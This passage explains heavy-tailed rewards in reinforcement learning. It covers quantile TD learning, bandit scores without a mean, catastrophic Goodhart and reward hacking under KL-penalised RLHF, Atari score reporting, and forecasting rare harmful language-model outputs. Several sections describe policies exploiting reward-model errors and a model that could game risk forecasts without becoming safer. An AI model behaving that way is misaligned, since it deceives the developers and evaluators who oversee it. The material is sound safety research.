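Quantile temporal-difference learning limits the updates in a different way. It stores m numbers for each state, which estimate evenly spaced quantiles of the return. After each transition, it compares every stored number with m targets, each consisting of the observed reward plus a discounted quantile estimate for the next state. The number for quantile τ changes by

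η × (τ − share of targets below it).

The targets affect an update only through the share of them that lie below the current estimate, so an update can never exceed the step size η. If η = 0.1 and all the targets lie above the estimated median, that estimate rises by 0.05, whether the reward was 10 or 10 million. To estimate the mean return, the algorithm averages the m quantile estimates.

*The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (Rowland, Tang and colleagues, 2023) compared this estimate with ordinary temporal-difference learning in small processes, using 128 quantiles and 1,000 repetitions. In tests that combined three kinds of transitions with rewards from Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, quantile learning had a substantially lower mean squared error. This distribution has a finite mean and infinite variance, and its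 tail index of 2 makes the test milder than the runs at 1.4 and 1.2. When both the transitions and the rewards were deterministic, ordinary learning was far more accurate, because its updates shrink with the error while those of quantile learning don't.

Limited updates introduce a bias, since an average of finitely many quantiles usually differs from the mean. Suppose a process ends after one Pareto reward with tail index 1.5, whose mean is 3. The average of 128 exact quantiles is about 2.71, and using 1,024 quantiles raises it only to 2.86. Rowland and colleagues prove that the bias vanishes as the number of quantiles m grows if all rewards have a finite mean, but it can vanish more slowly when the tails are heavier.

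*An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Rowland, Munos and colleagues, 2024) proves that the algorithm's quantile estimates converge with probability 1 if the step sizes shrink suitably. If the quantiles aren't unique, the estimates may converge to a set of possible solutions. Proofs for ordinary temporal-difference learning typically require a finite variance to keep the updates from growing too quickly. This proof doesn't need that condition because quantile updates are bounded, but it still assumes that every reward has a finite mean.

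The theorem therefore doesn't cover Cauchy rewards, even though the return has quantiles. With independent standard Cauchy rewards and a discount factor of 0.9, the return is a Cauchy variable with ten times the spread, so its median is 0 and its 75% quantile is 10. Without a mean, the individual quantiles are still meaningful, but their average can depend on how many the algorithm stores. For a single Pareto reward with tail index 1, the average is 6.8 with 128 quantiles and 8.9 with 1,024, and it grows without limit as the number of quantiles increases.

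### Choosing a score when there is no mean

In 2015, Cowan and Katehakis proposed ranking options by a chosen score of their reward distributions, which need not be the mean. An agent's performance is then measured by how often it chooses an option with less than the best score. This avoids defining regret in terms of expected reward, a definition that would be useless if several options had infinite means. Their examples include Pareto rewards, whose means may be infinite.

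The median is one possible score. A Pareto reward with minimum b and tail index a has a median of b × 2^(1/a). Suppose option A has minimum 1 and tail index 0.5, and option B has minimum 3 and tail index 1. Both means are infinite.

| Score | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 4 | 6 |
| 90% quantile | 100 | 30 |
| 99% quantile | 10,000 | 300 |

The median favours B, while the higher quantiles favour A. More data can make these scores more precise, but can't determine which one the agent should use. That depends on whether its owner cares about typical rewards or rare large ones. An agent that estimates a and b to calculate a score also relies on the rewards following a Pareto distribution.

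### The mean of medians

*Breaking the Moments Condition Barrier* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2021) instead assumes that each reward is a fixed number plus symmetric noise. The noise may have any positive tail index, so it may have no mean. The agent learns the fixed number, which is the centre of the reward's distribution.

The median of means doesn't work well here. With Cauchy noise, each block's average is as spread out as a single reward, so even with 100 rewards per block, the estimate is no more accurate than the median of one reward from each block. Zhong and colleagues instead take the median of each block, then average the medians. If the noise exceeds y in size with probability at most 1/yᵃ, then it exceeds 4^(1/a) with probability at most 1/4. This threshold is 4 for Cauchy noise (a = 1) and 16 for noise with tail index a = 0.5. The median of m rewards is further than this from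 the centre only if at least half of them are too high or at least half are too low, which has probability at most 2 × exp(−m/8).

Block medians therefore behave almost like rewards with bounded noise, so their average approaches the centre at nearly the usual rate of 1/√n. An agent can also pass the medians to almost any existing bandit algorithm and get a regret bound similar to the one it would have with well-behaved noise. Regret here is the total gap between the centre of the best option and the centres of the options chosen.

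The centre is well defined only when the reward distribution is symmetric. Otherwise, the block medians approach the distribution's median, which can rank options differently from the mean even when the mean exists. For example, an option that gives a reward of 100 with probability 1% and otherwise nothing has a mean of 1 but a median of 0, so medians rank it below a guaranteed reward of 0.5. The median would still be 0 if the rare outcome were a loss of 100, so the method would not account for that loss either.

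Even with symmetric noise, knowing which option has the highest centre may be of little use to an agent trying to get a high total reward. Suppose two options have centres 1 and 0 and independent standard Cauchy noise. In a single round, the better option gives the higher reward with probability 65%. After a million rounds of each, the probability that its total is higher is still 65%, because averaging Cauchy noise leaves its distribution unchanged. If the noise had a finite mean, that probability would approach 100% as the number of rounds grew.

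Centres also can't be added like means. Chen and Wang describe a result of Puccetti and colleagues that three standard Cauchy variables, each with centre 0, can depend on each other so that their average is always ln 2/π, about 0.22. An agent that valued three such rewards by adding their centres would value the total at 0, even though it is always about 0.66.

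## Language model training with a heavy-tailed reward error

The agents in the previous section could average away the noise in their rewards. But in language model training, the measured reward for a response can have an error that repeating the measurement doesn't correct. If these errors are heavy-tailed, a standard safeguard against them can fail, even if the mean reward is finite when training starts.

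Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with a base model, which assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Developers ask people to choose the better response from each of many pairs, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each response a score. They then train the base model to produce responses with high scores. The language model being trained is the policy, a complete response is a run, and its score is the return.

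Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of the response and X is the error. Training raises the mean of U, which can happen through X alone. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model and maximise

E[U] − β × KL(π, π₀),

where π is the trained model, π₀ is the base model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses from π, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each response is under π than under π₀. It is 0 if the two models are the same. The hope is that the reward model is accurate for the kinds of responses the base model gives, so that a policy close to the base model can't gain much from errors.

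### High measured reward at almost no cost

Kwa and colleagues consider a measured reward that has a finite mean and a heavy tail under the base model. They prove that for any M and any ε > 0, some policy has a mean measured reward above M and a KL divergence from the base model below ε.

One can build such a policy by choosing a high threshold t and raising the total probability of rewards above t to c/t, scaling all probabilities on the same side of the threshold by the same factor. This raises the mean by roughly c or more. The KL divergence is about c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which the probability above t rose. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t grows.

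Suppose the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t above 1. One response in 10¹² then has a reward above a million. Raising this share to 10⁻⁵ raises the mean by at least 10⁻⁵ × 10⁶ = 10, and in fact by about 20, because rewards above a million average two million. The KL cost is

10⁻⁵ × ln(10⁻⁵/10⁻¹²) − 10⁻⁵ ≈ 0.00015,

where the last term comes from the slightly lower probability of all other responses.

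If the reward instead exceeds t with probability e⁻ᵗ, the same shift raises the mean by about 10 but produces a KL divergence of about 10⁻⁵ × 10⁶ = 10. A higher threshold doesn't reduce the divergence, because the logarithm now grows as fast as t. The smallest KL divergence that raises the mean by 10 is 7.6, which is achieved by stretching the whole distribution.

| Threshold t | Probability moved above t | KL cost, tail 1/t² | KL cost, tail e⁻ᵗ |
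|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 10⁻² | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.00015 | 10.0 |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.0000002 | 10.0 |

When the reward error is heavy-tailed, no single bound covers the mean rewards of all policies close to the base model. A mixture of these policies can therefore have an infinite mean reward, as in the wait-then-stop process, even though its KL divergence from the base model is below ε.

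A language model chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but it can still reweight complete responses in this way because only one sequence of tokens leads to each response. To produce a desired distribution over responses, the model gives each token the probability it has under that distribution, given the tokens so far. The expected KL divergences of the individual token choices add up to the KL divergence between the desired and original distributions over responses.

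### What happens to utility

This result concerns only the measured reward and requires no assumption about how error and utility are related. If utility is light-tailed under the base model, the policy's mean utility approaches the base model's as the KL divergence between them goes to zero. A policy can then have an arbitrarily high measured reward and almost no gain in utility. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

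*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that if a quantity's tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, its mean can change by at most σ√(2 × KL). At a KL divergence of 0.00015, mean utility can therefore rise by at most 0.017σ, while the measured reward in the example rises by 20.

When the error is light-tailed, weakening the penalty can raise utility. Theorem 4 of Kwa and colleagues shows that the mean utility of the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches 0, provided that error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, utility has no upper limit, and U has a continuous distribution.

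Independence matters because of the form of the optimal policy, which multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to

exp(U/β) = exp(V/β) × exp(X/β).

If X is independent of V, the second factor does not change the distribution of V, so utility rises as much as it would without error. For example, if V and X are normal with standard deviations 2 and 1, then at β = 0.5 the mean utility rises by 8 and the mean error by 2.

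This optimal policy exists only if exp(U/β) has a finite mean under the base model. The mean is finite for every β if U has a normal tail, but only for β above 1 if the tail is e⁻ᵗ. If the tail is heavy, the mean is infinite for every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum, however strong the penalty.

Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate independence, and they give an example where obvious weaker conditions are not enough. Suppose the utility V is standard normal, and the error X is normal with standard deviation 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and 0 otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility. But a response with a measured reward of 20 is almost certainly a mediocre response with a large error. The mean utility of the responses that reach a required reward stays below 1, however high that reward is.

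### Selecting the highest scores

Tails also matter when developers filter responses by measured reward instead of using a KL penalty. Suppose they keep only responses whose measured reward exceeds t, and error and utility are independent. If the error has a regular heavy tail that is sufficiently heavier than utility's, the mean utility of the remaining responses approaches the base model's mean utility as t grows, because very high scores almost always come from a large error alone. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential in a sufficiently regular way, and utility has no upper limit, mean utility instead grows without limit.

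Kwa and colleagues simulated reward error with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. When the error had finite variance, they set the standard deviation of utility to twice that of the error. With normal errors, utility kept rising as n grew to 65,536. With lognormal or Student's t errors, utility typically rose at first, then began to fall once n reached the hundreds or thousands. With errors from the Lévy distribution, which has no finite mean, utility never rose noticeably.

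El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, independently reached a similar conclusion. They studied the correlation between a goal and its measure among the options with the highest measured values. With independent normal errors, this correlation falls to zero very slowly. If the error has a power-law tail heavier than the goal's, the correlation can become negative, so stricter selection does harm. If the error's tail also depends on the goal, the outcome can be far worse than not optimising. In one of their examples, the error has the same mean and variance at every level of the goal, yet selecting ever higher measured values drives the mean of the goal to minus infinity.

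However, a heavy tail in the measured reward does not have to come from errors. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) studies tasks with checkable answers and finds that best-of-n can keep improving under a heavy-tailed reward if correct responses dominate the tail.

### Penalties based on the probability ratio

The KL divergence uses only the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities, so an enormous ratio costs little if it affects few responses. The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself. If w is the ratio for a response, χ² is the mean of (w − 1)² over responses from the base model. Since w has a mean of 1 there, the change in the mean reward equals the mean of (w − 1)(U − μ), where μ is the base model's mean reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

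gain in mean reward ≤ √(χ² × Var(U)).

If the variance is finite, a small χ² therefore guarantees a small gain. In the example with tail 1/t², w is 10⁷ for rewards above a million, so χ² is about 10⁻¹² × 10¹⁴ = 100, while the KL divergence is 0.00015.

That example has infinite variance, so the inequality doesn't limit the gain. By shifting probability towards high rewards of many sizes at once, a policy can reach any mean reward at any positive χ². But the gain grows so slowly with the size of the rewards that, with χ² = 0.00015, a gain of 10 would require rewards with more than 140,000 digits. With a tail of 1/t³, the variance is 3/4, so a gain of 10 requires a χ² of at least 133.

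The Rényi divergence of order α is 1/(α − 1) times the logarithm of the mean of wᵅ over responses from the base model. At order 2 it equals log(1 + χ²), and as α approaches 1 it approaches the KL divergence. Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz, implies that a limit on this divergence also bounds the mean reward if |U| to the power α/(α − 1) has a finite mean. For a reward with tail index a, α must therefore exceed a/(a − 1), so heavier tails need higher orders.

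Another option is to limit w directly. Best-of-n sampling does this, since it makes no response more than n times as likely as under the base model. The mean reward therefore stays finite whenever the base model's mean reward is finite. If the reward has tail 1/t², the best of 1,000 responses has a mean reward of about 56. The table shows whether a fixed limit on each quantity bounds the gain in mean reward.

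| Chance of a reward above t | KL | Chi-squared | Rényi, order 3 | Largest ratio w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e⁻ᵗ | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| e^(−√t) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 1/t³ | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 1/t² | no | no | yes | yes |
| 1/t^1.5 | no | no | no | yes |

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove bounds for rewards whose tails fall at least as fast as exp(−(t/K)^θ) for some K. For θ below 1 this includes heavy tails, but it excludes power laws such as 1/t². At any order above 1, a limit D on the Rényi divergence keeps the gain below a constant multiple of

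2^(1/θ) × (D + c)^(1/θ) + 2,

where c depends on θ and the order. This rules out unlimited gains. It doesn't show that a small divergence means a small gain, because the bound stays positive at D = 0. For best-of-n, their bound on the gain grows like (log n)^(1/θ).

### Guarantees for utility

A limit on the measured reward doesn't ensure that utility rises. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a lower bound on the true gain that depends on the correlation r between measured and true reward under the base model. With both gains in standard deviations,

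true gain ≥ (measured gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))/r.

If r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a measured gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. If the same measured gain requires χ² = 4, the guaranteed minimum drops to −0.25. The bound doesn't require error and utility to be independent, but both rewards must have finite variances.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) also recommends a chi-squared penalty, to counter errors in estimating the reward from limited data. Moving to a new policy can multiply the typical size of these errors by up to √(1 + χ²). A chi-squared penalty with coefficient β offsets that growth and leaves a term proportional to 1/β. A larger β shrinks this term, but a β that is too large keeps the policy unnecessarily close to the base model.

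Laidlaw and colleagues compared KL and chi-squared penalties in RLHF, using a larger reward model in place of the true reward. The base model's true reward was 16.37. Without a penalty, the median over five runs fell to 9.16. The median was 16.81 with the best KL setting and 16.94 with the best chi-squared setting, a difference smaller than the spread between KL runs.

Capping the scores is a simpler safeguard. If every score lies between −B and B, the gain is at most B√(2 × KL), or about 1.7 for B = 100 and a KL divergence of 0.00015. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports that a lower cap substantially reduced reward hacking, in which a policy raises its measured reward without improving.

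Developers have to cap each score separately. If they instead apply a bounded function to the mean reward and then subtract the KL divergence, a heavy-tailed error allows a policy to get close to the maximum of this objective with almost no KL divergence. Every near-optimal policy then has a KL divergence near zero, so light-tailed utility stays close to the base model's. Capping can also introduce its own error. Kwa and colleagues note that a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

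### The measured tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 responses from the chat model Llama 2 7B with Starling alone. The scores looked roughly normal for the Pythia-based model on random tokens and for Starling on the chat model's responses. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous but consistent with a light tail.

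Random samples provide little information about very rare responses, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences with unusually high Starling scores. The best scored about 2.2, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to produce it. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would raise the mean score by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chat model. With the same KL divergence, a policy could keep only the highest-scoring one in roughly 600,000 of the chat model's responses.

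This is evidence against extreme tails in those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. A model with a limited response length has finitely many possible responses, so its reward is technically bounded. The practical question is whether the tail looks heavy over the range that training can reach. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, because heavy-tailed error and heavy-tailed utility could cancel. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe common open reward models as often approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

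Light tails haven't prevented reward hacking. In 2023 experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, true performance eventually fell as training raised the measured reward. Kwa and colleagues prefer the explanation that error and utility depend on each other, perhaps because responses with large errors have features that people dislike. They add that the reward models in those experiments may have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

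Developers could also choose the method based on the measured tail. According to *Whether or Where?* (2026), a method called Best-of-Tails uses the Hill estimator to decide how cautiously to select among sampled responses.

### Whether training finds such policies

The theorem shows that policies with high measured reward and little KL divergence exist, but training may not find them. With the tail 1/t², only one in 10¹² of the base model's responses has a reward above a million, so a run that samples a few million responses would almost certainly not include one. Kwa and colleagues also note that other policies can achieve high measured reward. They think training with a fixed penalty is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL divergence, in which case utility could still rise.

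An experiment with Pythia 1B, trained using PPO, tested whether training can find such a policy. The reward was a reward model's score, treated as the true utility, plus an artificial heavy-tailed error based on how often the response contained the token "the". The software adjusted the penalty to target a KL divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the model still wrote reasonable text but used "the" more than usual. Later, "the" filled much of its responses and the measured reward passed 10⁹. The model could reach this extreme gradually because it could add one "the" at a time. Capping the rewards would have prevented this outcome.

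Zhang and colleagues also made rewards heavy-tailed by raising the size of each score to a power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign. At the eighth power, a score of 3 becomes 6,561. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these rewards and scored its outputs with a stronger reward model. Under a KL penalty, these scores rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the base model. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, they usually rose and levelled off. But all these runs used β = 1, and the Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so the higher-order penalties were also stronger. Some of their advantage may come from strength alone.

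In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to attack an unmodified reward model by feeding it token sequences directly, without the prompt. Under a KL penalty, the attacked model's scores kept rising, while those of a separate reward model rose and then fell. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4, the separate model's scores levelled off. Training can therefore exploit a real reward model without artificial errors, at least in a setup designed for attack. It is less clear whether this was catastrophic Goodhart, because Zhang and colleagues show only that the rewards had a heavier tail than a normal distribution. An exponential tail is also heavier than normal, and limiting the KL divergence still bounds the gain when the tail is exponential.

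## Reporting scores on Atari games and rare harms in language models

After training, researchers test an agent or a language model on a limited number of runs and condense the results into a few numbers. A useful summary must exist, be possible to estimate from a few runs, and answer the evaluator's question. A summary that meets one of these conditions may fail another. If a return has a standard Cauchy distribution, its 99.9% quantile exists and is about 318, but 20 runs give almost no information about it. The same 20 runs give a decent estimate of the median, but the median doesn't help an evaluator who is worried about rare disasters.

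The table assumes that the return is finite on every run and that its tails follow a power law.

| Summary | Tail index needed | Estimating it from few runs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | above 2 | erratic unless the index exceeds 4 | How far do results spread around the mean? |
| Mean | above 1 | slow if the index is below 2 | What is the average over very many runs? |
| CVaR | above 1 in the bad tail | depends on the few worst runs | How bad are the worst cases on average? |
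| Quantile | any | easy near the median, hard near the extremes | What result do a given share of runs stay below? |
| Trimmed mean | any | usually easy | How does a typical run turn out? |
| Chance of passing a threshold | any | within about 0.1 after 100 runs | How often does a run cross a given line? |
| Mean of a bounded transform | any | error shrinks like 1/√n | How good are runs if extremes count only up to a limit? |

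A trimmed mean always exists because it averages only the values between two finite quantiles. If the tail index is between 1 and 2, the median of means is a safer estimate of the mean than the sample average. When an agent chooses randomly among policies, only the mean, the threshold probability and the bounded mean are sure to equal the weighted average of their values under the individual policies.

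### A hundred runs on 26 games

An Atari game of limited length has a bounded score, so every summary in the table exists. These summaries are hard to estimate, however, because a single training run can take days. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) measured how much this difficulty matters, and its recommendations shaped current practice.

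Agarwal and colleagues used the Atari 100k benchmark, in which an agent has 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play, to learn each of 26 games. Researchers rescale the scores so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1. Most earlier papers had trained each algorithm three or five times, averaged the runs for each game, and reported the median of the 26 averages. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times on every game. They then drew 100,000 smaller sets of runs from these and calculated the same median for each set. The spread of these medians shows how much a paper's reported median could have varied by chance.

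The medians varied enough to put published rankings in doubt. For instance, the algorithm DER may well be better than OTR, although OTR had the higher published median. When Agarwal and colleagues compared two sets of runs of the same algorithm, SPR, the medians could differ by 20% even with 100 runs in each set. Detecting a true improvement of 25% took 25 runs, and detecting one of 10% took 100.

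The median is also biased when there are few runs. Suppose one game always gives 0.4, another always gives 1, and a third gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. The true averages are 0.4, 1 and 0.5, so the true median is 0.5. With a single run per game, the median is 0.4 or 1 with equal probability, so its expected value is 0.7. For SPR, the expected median from five runs differed from that for 100 runs by 0.03, about a third of SPR's lead over a rival.

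Some papers had also reported the best score during training instead of the final one. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way as its competitor CURL, DER's results were far above CURL's published ones. The maximum grows with the number of evaluations, and fastest when the scores are heavy-tailed.

### Interquartile means and performance profiles

The mean over games avoids the median's bias but depends too much on a few games. On a longer, 55-game version of the benchmark, two algorithms had normalised scores above 50 on James Bond. That one game adds more than 0.9 to the mean, nearly as much as playing every game at human level would. The median has the opposite weakness, since an agent can score zero on almost half the games without lowering it.

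Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean (IQM), which pools the scores from all runs of all games, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With five runs on each of 26 games, it averages the middle 65 of 130 scores. Detecting the same improvement takes far fewer runs with the IQM than with the median, because the IQM averages half the scores, whereas the median depends on the values of only one or two.

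They also recommend reporting a confidence interval, calculated with the stratified bootstrap. A researcher resamples the existing runs for each game, with replacement, and recalculates the IQM. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The intervals were reliable with about ten runs per game but too narrow with three.

A performance profile shows the whole distribution of scores by plotting, for every score τ, the share of runs that exceed τ. The curve crosses 50% at the median of the pooled runs, and if scores are non-negative, the area under it is the mean. One extreme run among 130 can change the height of the curve by at most 1/130, but it can change the area without limit. With many games, two agents' curves usually cross, so neither agent stochastically dominates the other. On the longer benchmark, IQN looked better than Rainbow at thresholds of 2 and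 above but worse below 2, so their ranking depends on which scores matter to the evaluator.

The choice of scale alone can create a heavy tail. On Procgen, a set of 16 games that test generalisation, researchers usually divided each score by the score of PPO, a standard algorithm. This gave a few games very large ratios, which dominated the mean. Agarwal and colleagues suggest rescaling by each game's estimated minimum and maximum scores instead, which keeps the results within a fixed range.

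Later work follows these recommendations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested trained agents on simplified Atari games, such as a road-crossing game in which all the cars stand still. It used three trained agents per algorithm, with 30 evaluations each, and reported IQMs with 95% intervals. Over about 30 variations of 17 games, the IQM fell by at least 20% for every algorithm. The IQM suits this claim because a few disastrous variations could not have produced such drops.

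In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) compared three agents on Atari 100k with five runs per game. The IQM was 0.84 for an existing agent called BBF, 0.72 for a version with about five times as many parameters, and 0.96 for an ensemble of five BBF networks. They also reported bootstrap intervals and a performance profile, on which the ensemble had the highest curve overall. The ensemble beat BBF on only 15 of the 26 games, and if each game were decided by a fair coin flip, it would win at least 15 of them 28% of the time. The evidence for the ensemble therefore comes more from the size of its wins than from their number.

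### What trimming hides

Suppose an agent scores 100 in 80% of runs and −1 million in the other 20%. Its mean score is −199,920, but its interquartile mean (IQM) is 100, because the failures all fall in the bottom quarter of runs, which the IQM discards. The IQM would still be 100 if each failure scored −1 billion, or if the losses were so heavy-tailed that they had no finite mean.

The IQM is also unstable for this agent. If the failure rate were 26% instead of 20%, a few failures would fall in the middle half of the scores and the IQM would be −19,902. Even at 20%, an evaluator with 20 runs has about a 20% chance of seeing six or more failures. Trimming removes only five of them, so the reported IQM would then be around −100,000 or lower.

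A performance profile shows the problem, because its height at a score of 0 is 80% instead of 100%. The CVaR for the worst 20% of runs also shows it, because it is minus a million. But with five runs, there is a 33% chance of seeing no failure. Every summary is then 100, and the bootstrap interval shrinks to the single point 100, because resampling draws only from the observed scores.

Trimming extreme scores does little harm in Atari games, where a failed run only means a low score, but in safety testing it can discard the rare failures the evaluator wants to find.

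### Forecasting the riskiest query

A developer might test a language model on thousands of queries before users send it billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to forecast failures too rare to appear in the test. The method starts from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the harmful behaviour. This probability can be informative even if no response in the test was harmful.

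The forecast concerns the probability that one query in n exceeds, for an n much larger than the test set. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score

ψ = −log(−log p),

which spreads the values between 0 and 1 over the whole real line. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives three standard shapes for the far tail of a distribution. They assume the one called Gumbel. The logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ is then nearly a straight line in ψ. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

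If one query in n has an elicitation probability above p, then −log p falls as a power of n. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ p halves from 8 to 4 when n grows tenfold. If this pattern continues, one query in 10,000 exceeds 10⁻² and one in 100,000 exceeds 10⁻¹. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would therefore produce a harmful response about one time in ten. A test of 1,000 queries with one response each would almost certainly have found no harmful responses.

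Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries per substance and calculated the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence in response to each. They then used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models and their base models.

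The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, or 86% when extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Fitting a log-normal distribution to all the scores gave an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

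Low probabilities can also add up over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁵, the chance of at least one harmful response is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk from 1,000 test queries, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

The method assumes that users' queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Attackers who adapt to the model violate this assumption. The line is fitted to only ten points, so the result also depends on which queries happened to be in the test, and a small test may not reach the part of the tail where the points follow a straight line. The experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, but going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones would require six.

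### Training a model to have a predictable tail

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines why such forecasts fail. Chance variation in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast too high. If the tail of ψ is heavier than exponential, scores rise faster than the line and the forecast is too low, while a lighter tail makes it too high. The forecast can also be far too low if deployment includes a rare kind of query missing from the test, because the line then describes only the common kinds.

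They found such underestimates in real data. On toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots, they measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. Jones and colleagues had seen underestimates in only a third of cases, perhaps because they used one method to generate all their queries for a given substance.

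Forecasting cannot reveal the risk of an unseen kind of query if the common kinds carry no information about it, so Schwarzer and Niekum change the model itself. During training, they repeatedly split a set of queries into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, and penalise the squared error. A model could reduce this error by becoming riskier. In one run without a safeguard, the error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method therefore lets a query's score influence training only when that would lower the score.

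In the main language experiment, a model with 0.6 billion parameters has to keep a password secret. The small sets of 44 prompts usually contained none of the rare adversarial prompts, while the large sets of 891 usually contained at least one. In a second experiment, an agent crosses a grid in which a few layouts contain many traps. The table shows by what factor each method reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords or layouts. Calibration means correcting the forecast afterwards, based on its past errors.

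| Method | Password | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration alone | below 6 | 6 |
| Training to reduce risk | below 6 | 15 |
| Training to reduce risk, then calibration | below 6 | 26 |
| Training for forecasts | 60 | 14 |
| Training for forecasts, then calibration | 75 | 52 |

On the grid, ordinary training to reduce risk did as well as training for forecasts until calibration was added to both. In the password game, training for forecasts also lowered the highest risk about as much as direct training did. A version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the error by factors of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on WildChat, where the forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

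A model might learn to lower its score without becoming safer. The score in the password game covers only the first token of the reply, so the model could leak the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this with 8,064 longer replies from a larger model. The original leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained version in none. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters, mostly on synthetic tasks. The method also needs large sets of queries similar to those the model will later receive.

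### Estimating the chance of a harmful answer

Estimating the chance of any harmful answer takes many samples, so Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one fixed sentence instead. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much harm testing one answer per request can miss. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, first taking one answer per request by choosing the most likely token at each step, then sampling 10,000 answers per request. A separate model judged which answers were harmful.

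| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

If a model gives 10,000 harmless answers to a request, the probability of a harmful answer could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the 95% confidence level.

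Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples they need. They draw answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the probability of a harmful answer is 10⁻⁴ under the original model and 0.1 under the altered one, and every harmful answer has the same weight of 1/1,000. Among 500 samples from the altered model, about 50 are harmful, and their weights add up to about 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives an estimate of about 10⁻⁴. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would usually contain no harmful ones.

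In practice the weights vary, and a few enormous ones can dominate the estimate just as a few enormous rewards dominate a sample average. Angell and colleagues therefore keep the altered version close to the original. They then needed only 500 to 1,000 samples to match the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples. The method needs access to the model's parameters and depends on the judge being right. They tested it on single questions to models that don't reason at length before answering.

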